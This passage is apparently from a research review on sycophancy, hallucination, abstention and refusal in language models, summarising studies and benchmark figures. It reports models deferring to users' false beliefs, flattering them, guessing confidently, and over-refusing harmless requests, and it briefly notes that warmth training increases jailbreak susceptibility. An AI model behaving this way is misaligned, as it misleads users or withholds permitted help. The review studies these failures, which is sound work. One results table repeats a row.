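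The tests would also have to distinguish sycophancy from leniency and warmth. Pulipaka and colleagues have built a benchmark that does this, with 500 scenarios in which a simulated user sends five messages. In the example that explains the scoring, a team lead wants help with a complaint about a colleague who missed a deadline, and suspects that the delay was deliberate. A model fails on sycophancy if it accepts the accusation because the user insists. It also fails if it still calls the motive unproven after the user produces a message in which the colleague admits the delay was deliberate. A separate score records whether the model acknowledges the user's frustration. A model that agrees with everyone and a model that never changes its mind would both do badly, whereas one of them could do well on a test that counts only one kind of mistake.

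The closest equivalent for hallucination would be to apply the rephrasing test to tasks with a source document, such as summarization. Kim and colleagues used only questions the models had to answer from memory, so nobody knows whether errors that disappear after rephrasing have anything in common with sentences that the source doesn't support.

None of these tests would show whether the behaviors do the same harm. That would take experiments that give some people flattery, others false agreement and others softened criticism, then measure the same outcomes for everyone. The *Science* experiments measured apologies and the debugging study measured working code, so their results can't be compared directly.

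## How much should a model agree with its user?

Every sycophancy score depends on a decision about how much agreement is right. Researchers have used at least four baselines: the correct answer, the verdict of a human crowd, a rational update on the evidence, and the user's wishes.

These baselines can lead to different judgments of the same reply. Suppose the user with the blood pressure pills feels dizzy and blames the pills, and the chatbot agrees. If a doctor later finds that an ear infection caused the dizziness, the chatbot was wrong. If most people would also have blamed the pills, its answer was not unusual compared with a crowd's. By a rational baseline, the judgment depends on how strongly the evidence pointed to the pills at the time. And if the user mainly wanted permission to stop taking the pills, the chatbot gave them what they wanted, though probably not what they would want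 if they later had a stroke.

| Baseline | Agreement is excessive when | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct answer | the model endorses something false | Many questions have no agreed answer, and a model can be right by luck. |
| Human crowd | the model agrees more often than people do | The crowd can be harsh, biased or wrong. |
| Rational update | the model moves further than the evidence justifies | Somebody has to decide what an opinion is worth as evidence. |
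| User's wishes | the user would not want the agreement | People want different things now and later. |

Pushback tests measure a model's agreement against the correct answer, while ELEPHANT compares it with how often a crowd affirms users. The crowd's rate is a weaker standard than it appears, because a model could match it while affirming the wrong users.

A user's wishes are hard to use as a guide because they conflict. OpenAI was misled with the GPT-4o update roughly because it went by what users liked as they read. Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, built a benchmark of 250 scenarios in which a long-term goal conflicts with an immediate preference, such as wanting to avoid injury but liking extreme workouts. They score the model on the basis that it should serve the goal. That seems reasonable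 for workouts, but it means the researchers, not the user, decide which wish counts.

### An opinion as evidence

A user's opinion often carries some information, so a model that moves toward it may be reasoning well. Under the rational baseline, only movement beyond what that information justifies is sycophantic.

Bayes' rule gives the justified amount. If X is a claim and E is a piece of evidence, the probability of X after seeing E is

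P(X|E) = P(E|X) × P(X) / [P(E|X) × P(X) + P(E|not X) × P(not X)].

Suppose the chatbot starts with a 30% probability that the pills cause the dizziness, and that users in this position blame their pills 60% of the time when the pills are the cause and 40% of the time when they aren't. Once the user blames the pills, the probability should rise to (0.6 × 0.3) / (0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.7), or 39%. Jumping to 70% would overshoot by 31 points, and staying at 30% would ignore weak but real evidence.

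How far a chatbot should move toward a user's view depends on who the user is. If the user is a nurse who would blame the pills 90% of the time when they are the cause and only 20% of the time otherwise, the chatbot should put the probability that the pills are the cause at 66%. Repetition adds no evidence, so if a user says the same thing five times, the answer is still 39%. A chatbot that treated each repetition as fresh evidence would reach 76%.

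In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) turned this idea into a test that needs no correct answers. They asked models for probabilities on three kinds of question: how a conversation would end, whether an action was moral, and whether an action was acceptable in a particular culture. The first version of each prompt gave some evidence but no one's opinion. In the second, a named person believed that the outcome would occur, and in the third, "I" replaced the name. They measured sycophancy as the difference between the last two answers, because an opinion should be about equally strong evidence whether it comes from the user or a stranger.

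Atwell and colleagues report the changes as differences in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), which makes changes near 0% and 100% comparable with those in the middle. On this scale, the justified move from 30% to 39% in the example is about 0.41.

| Model | Shift toward a named person's opinion | Further shift when the opinion is the user's |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.04 (not significant) | 1.16 |
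| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.08 | 0.62 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.18 (not significant) | 0.20 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.08 (not significant) | 0.07 |

Every model shifted further toward an opinion when it was the user's than when it was a stranger's, but the size of the difference varied widely. A shift of 1.16 would take a model from 50% to 76%, while a shift of 0.07 would take it only to 52%. The named-stranger control matters most for GPT-4o mini, which moved 0.40 in total toward the user's opinion. Without the control, it would have looked about five times as sycophantic.

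The assumption that a user and a stranger deserve equal weight suits these tasks, where the user apparently has no inside knowledge. It suits advice much less well, because the user with the pills, unlike a neighbor, knows when the dizziness started.

BASIL's second measure has a bigger problem, because it gives the user's opinion no weight as evidence. It uses each model's own probabilities to calculate what the model should conclude from the original evidence, then checks whether adding an opinion moves the model closer to that conclusion or further away. A model that correctly moved from 30% to 39% would be scored as making an error, which contradicts the paper's own starting point. The error can also shrink by accident, when a model was too cautious and the user pushed it the right way. Atwell and colleagues recognize this and don't count the smaller error as better reasoning.

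They also fine-tuned the smallest Llama on its own most consistent answers, which mostly taught it to defer to everyone. Its shift toward a user's opinion fell only from 1.16 to 0.78, while its shift toward a named stranger's opinion rose from almost zero to 0.66. The difference between the two shifts fell from 1.16 to 0.12, but this 90% drop overstates the reduction in sycophancy because most of it came from the model deferring more to the stranger.

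### What warmth does to accuracy

HCI research gives developers good reasons to make chatbots kinder, especially when they correct or refuse someone. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested for drawbacks in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite the replies to be warmer without changing their content. They then fine-tuned Llama 8B and 70B, Mistral Small, Qwen 32B and GPT-4o on the rewritten conversations.

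The warm models made more errors than the original models on all four kinds of question tested. Error rates rose by 4.9 points on general knowledge questions, 5.4 on questions about conspiracy theories, 8.4 on questions that invite common misconceptions and 8.6 on medical exam questions. The average increase was 7.4 points. The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which is well above these averages and doesn't represent the typical effect.

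The gap between warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when the user's message also expressed sadness, and shrank to 5.2 points when it expressed admiration for the model. Anger and happiness made no significant difference.

To measure sycophancy, the researchers added a wrong belief to the question. For example, a user might ask for the capital of France and suggest London. The gap was then 11 points. The warm models were already about 7 points worse when the user suggested nothing, so only around 4 of those points come from a greater tendency to go along with the user. The rest is ordinary inaccuracy, which would have looked like sycophancy if every question had included a wrong belief.

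Four further checks make it hard to dismiss the result as a side effect of fine-tuning:

- The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for the small Llama, which lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. They also refused harmful requests about as often.
- Their replies were shorter (734 characters on average, compared with 877), but adjusting for length only reduced the effect from 7.4 points to 7.0.
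- Three models fine-tuned on cold, concise versions of the same replies did about as well as the originals or better. Their error rates ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower.
- Asking three models to be warm in their instructions, without any training, also cost accuracy, though less and less consistently.

The cold models are the most convincing of these, because they went through the same process with a different style. But the warm rewriting added validating language as well as empathy and informal language, and validating language is close to what many researchers mean by sycophancy. The experiment therefore shows that the combination reduces accuracy, not that a friendly tone would do so on its own.

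Ibrahim and colleagues accept that other ways of adding warmth might work better, and suggest training on replies that disagree warmly, as a skilled therapist might. *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (Cheung and Yang, 2026) investigates a similar idea for security. Cheung and Yang report that warmth training makes models easier to jailbreak, which the test of plain harmful requests had not revealed. To find out whether the training data are responsible, they rewrite the user's side of the conversations to be disagreeable and pair it with warm, calming replies. The resulting data at least include examples of being kind without giving in.

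The result also helps explain an apparent conflict with the *Science* experiments, in which a warmer tone did not change people's judgments. Those experiments varied the tone and kept the verdict the same, but a developer who trains a model for tone may also change its verdict.

### People who want validation

Some people want more of the behavior that these studies try to reduce. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *LLM Sycophancy*, analyzed Reddit discussions about sycophantic chatbots. Many users were wary of sycophancy, so they compared answers across chatbots, looked for inconsistencies and wrote prompts to make the model less agreeable. But people dealing with trauma, mental health problems or isolation sought out affirming replies and valued them as emotional support. Noshin and colleagues conclude that developers should adapt sycophancy to the context rather than try to eliminate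 it everywhere.

This is good evidence that the demand exists, and a developer who removed all affirmation would take it away from people who may have few other sources. It's much weaker evidence that the affirmation helps them. People who post about a chatbot on Reddit are not a representative sample, and people can easily value a reply that harms them, as the experiments on quarrels and debugging showed.

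In the warmth experiment, warm models lost the most accuracy when users sounded sad, so the people most likely to want a warm chatbot may get the least reliable answers from it. Removing validation to protect these users' judgment would also remove the support they say they value.

Part of the conflict may be over what "sycophantic" means. Li and colleagues would call a reply sycophantic only if the user expresses a belief, preference or view of themselves, the model shifts toward it, and the shift makes the reply worse as reasoning, for example by leaving out a needed correction. Telling a grieving user that their sadness makes sense would meet the first two conditions at most, but ELEPHANT's scoring counts it toward the validation rate.

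If Li and colleagues are right, a chatbot can validate feelings freely as long as it doesn't validate false claims. That is probably the best available compromise, and it would satisfy many of the users in the Reddit study. But it won't satisfy everyone, because users often make claims when they express feelings. A user who says "I'm so hurt that my sister is trying to ruin my wedding" has described an emotion and made an accusation, and may take any doubt about the accusation as a lack of sympathy.

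### When the model knows who is asking

In principle, personalization should help a model adjust its manner to the user without changing its judgment. Kelley and Riedl tested this by giving nine models invented user personas with randomly chosen traits such as age, education and personality. GPT-4o mini then compared the personalized replies with generic ones.

Personalization generally increased emotional validation and hedging, but its effect on the models' independence depended on the setting. When people asked for personal advice, models with a persona were less likely to accept the user's framing of the problem, often because they used the user's traits to suggest a different explanation. In debates, the models became more open to the user's position. On factual questions, personalization did not systematically increase sycophancy.

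In a longer test, one copy of a Qwen model defended a position for ten rounds against another copy. It gave up its position significantly more often when the challenger argued from personal experience than when the challenger used generic arguments. Kelley and Riedl treat this as sycophancy, but part of the shift may have been justified under the rational baseline. A first-hand account is evidence, and the defending model had no way of knowing that a researcher's program had invented these accounts.

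The results on moral dilemmas also conflict with earlier work. Kelley and Riedl found that personas did not change how far models accepted the user's framing or how they assigned responsibility. Jain and colleagues, using posts from the same Reddit forum, had found that memory profiles made some models much more sycophantic. The difference has at least two plausible explanations. Jain and colleagues built their profiles from students' real conversations, while Kelley and Riedl used random personas. Kelley and Riedl also rewrote the posts in neutral language, which removed much of the user's version of events.

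Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, tested 13 models with a user profile, with a store of past conversations, with both and with neither. The stored conversations were related to the questions but contained nothing that answered them, so they gave the models little good reason to change an answer.

On average, the models' scores worsened by 61.7% for sycophancy, 45.9% for bringing up irrelevant personal details and 41.7% for narrowing the range of suggestions. These figures are changes in scores, not percentages of replies. The sycophancy judge compared each personalized reply with the same model's generic one and looked for drift toward the user's preferences. That comparison is sensible for a factual question, but if a user asks which job to take, a reply that ignores their preferences would be useless, so some drift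 is the purpose of personalization.

Together, the studies give developers more reason to worry about profiles and memory than about personalization in general. A persona sometimes made models more likely to challenge a user, but no study found that personalization made them less validating overall.

### What companies and legislators have written

Companies' rules for their models also rest on different baselines. According to Ye and colleagues, OpenAI's Model Spec treats sycophancy as a failure of the model as a source of accurate information and focuses on the positions users take. Anthropic's constitution treats it as a failure of character in someone the user trusts and focuses on how the model treats the user as a person. OpenAI's baseline is closer to a correct answer, while Anthropic's is closer to the user's long-term interests. Ye and colleagues find that neither document clearly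 covers subtler behavior, such as selective framing or leaving out counterarguments.

Both companies also want their models to be warm. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that OpenAI aims for empathetic, engaging models and that Anthropic wants its models to have a warm relationship with users. Their experiment suggests that developers can't assume the two aims are independent.

In Anthropic's 2026 data on people who asked Claude for guidance, which Ye and colleagues cite, Claude's rate of sycophancy was 18% in conversations where the user pushed back and 9% in the others. This fits the experiments in which models gave way under pressure. It doesn't prove that the pushback caused the difference, because users may push back most on the subjects where Claude is already more likely to flatter them.

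California legislators at first defined excessive sycophancy in SB 1119, a bill on companion chatbots for children, by its effect on the user's autonomy. The June version added that validation was sycophantic only if its main purpose or effect was to increase engagement (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 1119*, 2026).

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on September 10, 2026, without that definition. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), doesn't mention sycophancy. From July 1, 2027, companies that let children use companion chatbots must take reasonable measures to prevent "excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context". They must also try to stop the chatbot from encouraging children to rely on it for emotional support, and must turn off memory of past conversations by default. In *Adam's Law*, Eichen and Leong (2026)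 expect the law to apply to some general-purpose chatbots, because it covers any system that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship.

The new wording is easier to enforce, because an auditor can read a reply and look for flattery. But it covers less, because a chatbot can agree with a child's false belief without praising anyone. Rehani and colleagues found that people distrust flattery but hardly mind agreement, so the clause targets the kind of sycophancy that users are most likely to notice for themselves. The law also doesn't provide a baseline for judging what is "disproportionate to the context".

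New York's A10379 had similar language about impaired autonomy when Ye and colleagues examined it in May. The version lawmakers passed may differ, since the text from the New York State Assembly (2026) shows more than one round of amendments. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* (2026) reports that the bill passed the Assembly unanimously on June 5, after passing the Senate earlier that week, and went to Governor Kathy Hochul.

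### Facts and values

Several of these disagreements are about facts that researchers could test. They could find out whether warmth has to reduce accuracy by training models on kind but firm replies and repeating the Oxford tests of Ibrahim and colleagues. They could estimate how much weight users' opinions deserve as evidence by checking how often users are right on different subjects. The most important unknown is how months of validation affect someone who is isolated or unwell. A trial could randomly assign such people to an affirming chatbot or to one that is warm but willing to disagree, then track their loneliness, treatment and relationships.

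Other disagreements would remain even with perfect data. Suppose the trial found that the affirming chatbot made 100 lonely people feel better and led three of them to drop a treatment they needed. Measurement can't settle whether that is acceptable. An adult who understood the risk might still choose the chatbot, and people who put autonomy first would let them. Others would say a company shouldn't sell a product that works this way, whatever its customers prefer.

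The argument from autonomy is weaker for children and for users who ask about a quarrel. Children are less able to judge the risk, which is a good reason for California to have started with them. In a quarrel, some of the harm falls on the other person, who didn't choose to use the chatbot. A developer could reasonably allow more validation when a user talks about their own grief than when they ask whether their sister owes them an apology.

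## Should an unsure model answer or abstain?

A model can correct a user only if it has better information than the user. When it doesn't, it can guess, hedge or abstain. Researchers often propose abstention as a remedy for hallucination, because a model that says "I don't know" has not said anything false. But the user still has no answer, and most hallucination scores don't reflect this.

### Why guessing pays

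*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers train and test models in ways that reward guessing. In one example, the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates.

Kalai and colleagues explain hallucination partly by the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Birthdays follow no pattern, so the model can't work out one it has never seen. If many birthdays appear only once in the training data, many others probably don't appear at all. Kalai and colleagues prove that if 20% of the birthday facts appear exactly once, a model at this stage should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the data contain no errors. The proof assumes the model is roughly calibrated, meaning its probabilities match how often it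 is right. A program that looked up answers in a fixed list and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate, so the proof doesn't make hallucination inevitable.

Later training could teach a model to abstain in the same way, but the usual scoring discourages it. A benchmark that reports accuracy gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A random guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point, so guessing scores higher on average than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth gave partial credit, but under its instructions "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair answer that contains a hallucination.

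They propose penalizing wrong answers and stating the penalty in the question. A right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is a chosen confidence threshold. If the model has a probability p of being right, answering earns on average

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t).

Answering is better than abstaining when this is above 0, which means that p(1 − t) > t(1 − p). Both sides contain −pt, so the condition reduces to p > t. The model should answer only when its confidence exceeds the threshold.

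For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points (the 2025 paper misprints it as 2). On average, answering at 90% confidence earns 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 points, answering at 75% earns nothing, and answering at 50% loses 1 point. Setting t to 0 removes the penalty and gives ordinary accuracy scoring.

Ideally, the penalty for a wrong answer would reflect the harm it does, which is small if the question is what an acronym stands for and large if it is how many people an elevator can carry. Kalai and colleagues consider this impractical because the harm varies with the user and the application. They prefer to state a somewhat arbitrary threshold openly and test whether the model adjusts to it.

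### Counting wrong and missing answers separately

*Nature* published a revised version of the work in 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. The paper compares two small OpenAI models on 4,326 short factual questions, first with no scoring rule in the prompt and then with an instruction to always make a best guess.

| Model | Instruction | Right | Wrong | No answer |
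| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5-mini | None | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | None | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | Always guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini | Always guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

A leaderboard based on accuracy would rank o4-mini above GPT-5-mini, although o4-mini was wrong almost four times as often. Its lead came from guessing, since GPT-5-mini did slightly better when both had to answer. When it had to answer, GPT-5-mini attempted another 61.7% of the questions, but its accuracy rose by only 5.8 points. About 9% of those extra guesses were right, so most of its abstentions had been sensible.

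The same paper tested a simple way to reduce guessing on four leading models. The model answers twice, and abstains if it judges the two answers inconsistent. Under ordinary scoring, this lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 49% to 42% and Grok 4's from 49% to 36%. When the question stated a penalty of 1 point for a wrong answer, GPT-5's average score rose from 0.18 to 0.30, and the other three models improved too. Without the method, all four scored below 0 when the penalty was 3 or 9 points, which is worse than if they had abstained on every question.

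These results show clearly that a useful method lowers accuracy scores. They are weaker evidence that hallucination persists because of such scores, since nobody observed developers rejecting the method for lowering them. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a plain-language summary of the argument, accepts that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations.

At least one widely used benchmark, AA-Omniscience, now penalizes errors. When Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests AI models, launched it in November 2025, the leading models scored only slightly above 0, meaning they gave barely more right answers than wrong ones. By early November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had reached 54 out of 100 on the revised version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. The revision removed questions that had become too easy and lowered most models' scores, so it doesn't explain the improvement.

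Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%, but a lower net score of 46. If the net score is right answers minus wrong ones, the published figures imply roughly these results per 100 questions. The last two columns show how the scores change with the penalty for a wrong answer.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Score, penalty 1 | Score, penalty 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
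| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 22 | 10 | 46 | 2 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 | 5 | 37 | 54 | 45 |

Fable is the better choice only if a wrong answer does less than about half as much harm as a right answer does good. That may be true for someone who can easily check each answer, but not for someone who has to rely on it.

The benchmark's "hallucination rate" is also easy to misread. It is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model didn't answer correctly. Fable's would be about 69% (22 of 32), which a casual reader could take to mean that most of its answers are false.

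### The same threshold for two groups

Suppose two groups of users each ask a calibrated model 100 questions. For group A, the model is 90% confident on 80 questions and 50% confident on the other 20. For group B, it is 90% confident on 50 questions and 50% confident on the other 50, perhaps because less of the training data is in group B's language. The table compares always answering with answering only when the model's confidence is above 75%.

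| Policy | Group | Right | Wrong | No answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always answer | A | 82 | 18 | 0 |
| Always answer | B | 70 | 30 | 0 |
| Answer above 75% | A | 72 | 8 | 20 |
| Answer above 75% | B | 45 | 5 | 50 |

An NLP benchmark that counted hallucinations would show that abstention helped group B most. B's wrong answers fall from 30 to 5, fewer than A's 8, and 90% of the answers each group receives are right. But a fairness audit that counted right answers would show that the gap between the groups grew from 12 to 27, and that B now gets no answer to half of its questions.

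An alignment researcher would see a model doing what it is rewarded for and applying the same threshold to everyone. A security researcher would welcome the drop in false answers from 48 to 13 across the two groups, but would check whether an attacker could predict the remaining 13. HCI researchers would want to know what group B's users did about their 50 unanswered questions, but none of these scores measures that.

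Whether abstention disadvantages B depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. With a penalty of 3 per wrong answer, abstaining raises A's score from 28 to 48 and B's from −20 to 30, so both groups benefit and the gap shrinks from 48 to 18. With a penalty of 1, the gap is 24 either way, and with no penalty, abstaining widens it. An audit that counts only right answers treats a wrong answer as no worse than no answer, which is a poor assumption for medical advice.

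The scoring rule also makes a questionable assumption, because it gives an unanswered question 0 points no matter who asked it. When a chatbot abstains, people who can call a doctor lose little, but people who can't may lose a lot. Still, if a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 3, a guess at 50% confidence loses a point on average. Such a guess would serve people who can't call a doctor better than abstaining only if going without an answer hurt them more than a right answer would help them.

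Real models may also be less calibrated for one group than for another. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) tested older image and text classifiers on five datasets. As the classifiers abstained more, their average accuracy on the remaining items rose, but their accuracy for the worst-served group rose less or even fell. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, abstaining on half of the items raised accuracy from 65% to 75% for the worst-served group and from 77% to 95% for the next group. On a task about hair color in photos, accuracy for the worst-served group fell.

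The classifiers had learned misleading cues, which made them confidently wrong. For example, doctors treat fluid around the lung with a chest tube, so a classifier can learn to look for the tube and miss the fluid in patients who haven't been treated. If something similar made the model overconfident about group B, so that only 70% of its "90%" answers were right, B would get 35 right answers and 15 wrong ones. B would then have fewer right answers and more wrong ones than A.

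Jones and colleagues got better results by first training classifiers to be about equally accurate for every group. Abstention then helped every group, but this method requires knowing each person's group during training. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) instead caps the error rate for each group, but acknowledges that this does not equalize how often each group gets an answer. In the constructed example, both groups have a 10% error rate on the questions the model answers, but one group gets answers less often. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) warns that abstention can amplify existing disparities when a model's uncertainty is concentrated in under-represented groups.

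Studies of abstention in language models have found gaps between languages. In *Teaching LLMs to Abstain across Languages via Multilingual Feedback* (2024), the largest gaps were often on Western topics such as US history, and the smallest were on subjects such as high school physics. *Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey of abstention research, also reports large differences between languages with plenty of training data and those with little.

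*More Capable, Less Faithful* (2026) gave models solvable and unsolvable math problems in English, French and Greek. When the prompt warned that a problem might have no solution, the Gemma 4 and Qwen3 models identified the unsolvable ones about equally often in all three languages, but they wrongly rejected solvable problems more often in French and Greek than in English. With the standard prompt, the Qwen3 models did better in Greek than in English, so a small change in wording can reverse which users get better results.

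A model that abstains more often for some groups than others is not always unfair. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) studied models that predict how students will do on math questions and that abstained about a fifth of the time. The rate was nearly the same for girls and boys (19% to 22%), but rose from 15–18% for younger students to 22–29% for older ones. The paper attributes the rise to harder questions and does not consider it unfair. That is reasonable when the questions are harder. The same argument would be a weak defense of a chatbot that abstained more in Greek than in English, because the facts are no harder to know in Greek and the developer chose what data to collect.

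### Answering with a hedge

A model can also give its best answer and say that it is unsure. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) had 404 people in the United States answer eight yes-or-no medical questions, using any resources they liked. Most also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on four questions and wrong on the other four.

In one group, a random half of the AI's answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems like". In another, the hedges were impersonal, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". A third group saw the AI's answers without hedges, and a fourth saw no AI answers.

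| Group | Same answer as the AI | Correct answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |

Only the first-person hedges made a statistically significant difference compared with no hedges. They helped users most, but a company would be least keen to adopt them because they also reduced people's desire to use the system, from 3.25 to 2.91 on a five-point scale. The impersonal hedges did not have this effect.

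The hedges were random, so they didn't indicate which answers were wrong. They seem to have worked by making people more careful. After a first-person hedge, participants were less likely to say they had relied on the AI's answer and more likely to say they had searched the web. Hedges that appeared mainly on wrong answers would presumably help more. Caution was unusually valuable here because the AI was wrong half the time. On a more accurate system, random hedges could do more harm than good.

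The study did not test abstention, but the group without AI answers gives a rough idea of how people do without an answer from the system. On questions the AI got right, 89.2% of people's answers were correct after a first-person hedge, compared with 77.9% in the group without AI. On questions the AI got wrong, the figures were 52.0% and 64.7%. A hedged answer therefore raised accuracy by 11.3 points when it was right and lowered accuracy by 12.7 points when it was wrong, so it was better than no answer if it had at least a 53% chance of being right.

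The same calculation for the AI that never hedged gives a threshold of about 75%, because its wrong answers misled people much more: when it was wrong, only 33.0% of people's answers were correct. These estimates come from an exploratory analysis of eight questions and have wide margins of error. Still, they suggest that at some levels of confidence a hedged answer is worth giving and an unhedged one is not.

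Small changes in wording can matter a great deal. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) lists how often people relied on an answer after different phrases:

| Phrase before the answer | People relied on it |
| --- | --- |
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
| "I'm quite sure it's" | 92% |

All of these figures are multiples of 4%, which suggests only about 25 responses per phrase. But the 40-point gap between "pretty sure" and "quite sure" is too large to attribute to chance. A developer who trains a model to express doubt without testing the phrases on people could easily produce an effect they didn't intend.

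*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), a later experiment with medical questions, found that many participants checked the AI's answers even when it showed no uncertainty information, perhaps because the interface made checking easy. When it showed this information, several participants complained that they couldn't tell how it was calculated, and some simply trusted the AI. An uncertainty display may therefore add little for people who already check answers, and may not affect those who never do.

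### Objections to abstention

A fair criticism of abstention is that it makes a model less useful. Few people would keep using a chatbot that left 63% of their questions unanswered, as GPT-5-mini did on that deliberately difficult test. Users also rarely tell a chatbot how confident it must be to answer, so even a model that follows a stated threshold perfectly in a test would usually have to infer one in ordinary use.

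One reply is that an unsure model can often give a less specific answer that it is more sure of. Asked for Kalai's birthday, it could say "sometime in autumn", which is correct. In the blood pressure exchange, a chatbot unsure whether the user still needs the pills could instead ask for recent readings. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that tests that sort every reply into right, wrong or unanswered may give no credit for either response.

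Poor calibration is a more serious problem, because a threshold doesn't help if the model is confident in its errors. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites a study in which models reported an average confidence of 94% in their explanations, regardless of quality. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that asking a model the same question several times can miss errors that it makes consistently. One example is the invented package names that models kept repeating in the study by Spracklen and colleagues.

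Supporters can answer that the model already contains some of the missing information. Kalai and colleagues point out that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterward. In the study by Kim, Gal and colleagues, simply inviting models to admit ignorance turned many confident errors into expressions of doubt. Neither finding helps with a false belief the model holds consistently. Correcting one requires better data or an outside source.

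Users may also stop using an assistant that abstains too often. *Learning from AVA* (2026) interviewed users of an assistant for policy and development research that abstains when it lacks evidence. Participants generally welcomed this in high-stakes work, and some took "I don't know" as a cue to rephrase the question. But one said they were "just going to go and use Google" if the assistant kept saying it.

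Going to Google might be a good outcome for that user. In the medical experiment, people without AI answers nearly always searched the web, and they did at least as well as any other group. It would be bad if users switched to a chatbot that guesses more confidently. A company whose model abstains more than its competitors' models takes that risk alone, which is a good argument for changing the benchmarks they all report.

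To settle how often a model should abstain, researchers would need to follow people after they get an answer, a hedge or no answer. They could randomly assign people with their own questions to three versions of the same model, one for each response, and record what each person found elsewhere and finally believed or did. They would have to separate the results by language and by access to other help, because an average could hide different results for a group like B. If people who got no answer usually found a right one elsewhere, a high threshold for answering would do little harm. If group B's users mostly gave up, the developer would have a strong reason to collect the missing data, since lowering the threshold would only give those users answers that are wrong half the time.

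## Is a refusal a success or a failure?

Everyone can agree that correctly answering a factual question is better than abstaining, but there is no such agreement about refusals, because some requests should go unanswered. Many safety tests count the reply "I can't assist with that" as a success, over-refusal tests count it as an error, and many bias audits discard it as missing data.

The table shows how these tests would treat that reply to three questions: how to forge a prescription, whether it is safe to stop taking blood pressure pills, and when a Muslim patient should take the pills while fasting for Ramadan.

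| Test | Forging a prescription | Stopping the pills | Pills during Ramadan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety test | Success | Safe, if included | Safe, if included |
| Over-refusal test | Correct, if included as a control | Error | Error |
| Bias audit that filters out refusals | Not included | Not included | Missing data |
| Bias audit that keeps refusals | Not included | Not included | Usually "unbiased" |

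A model that refused everything would get a perfect score on the safety test and the worst possible score on the over-refusal test, and the filtered bias audit would have no answers left to score. The problem with the Ramadan question is the one these tests are most likely to miss. An over-refusal test would count the refusal as an error, but usually wouldn't record that the question was about a Muslim.

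Companies that test models' general ability face the same choice. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Vals AI published two sets of scores for Claude Fable 5. One counted every refusal as a failure, and the other used Claude Opus 4.8's answers in place of the refusals.

### Two error rates

Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, measured both kinds of error in 21 open models. They used about 340,000 prompts from four benchmarks: XSTest, OR-Bench, ToxiGen (hateful and harmless statements about 13 groups) and BOLD (harmless prompts drawn from Wikipedia). A language model labeled each reply as a refusal, a safe answer or an unsafe answer. The *over-refusal rate* is the share of harmless prompts that a model refused, and the *harmful compliance rate* is the share of toxic prompts to which it gave an unsafe answer. These are some of the results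 on OR-Bench:

| Model | Over-refusal | Harmful compliance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.67% | 0.46% |
| Qwen 1.5 7B | 0.85% | 4.30% |
| Qwen 2 7B | 2.91% | 0.33% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Airavata 7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |
| Airavata 7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Despite the paper's title, the two rates were almost uncorrelated across models (−0.03), and Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that they are effectively independent. But the result depends heavily on Airavata, a small Indian model that did badly on both. Without it, the published figures give a correlation of −0.38, the direction a trade-off would produce. About 20 models are too few to be sure of either number.

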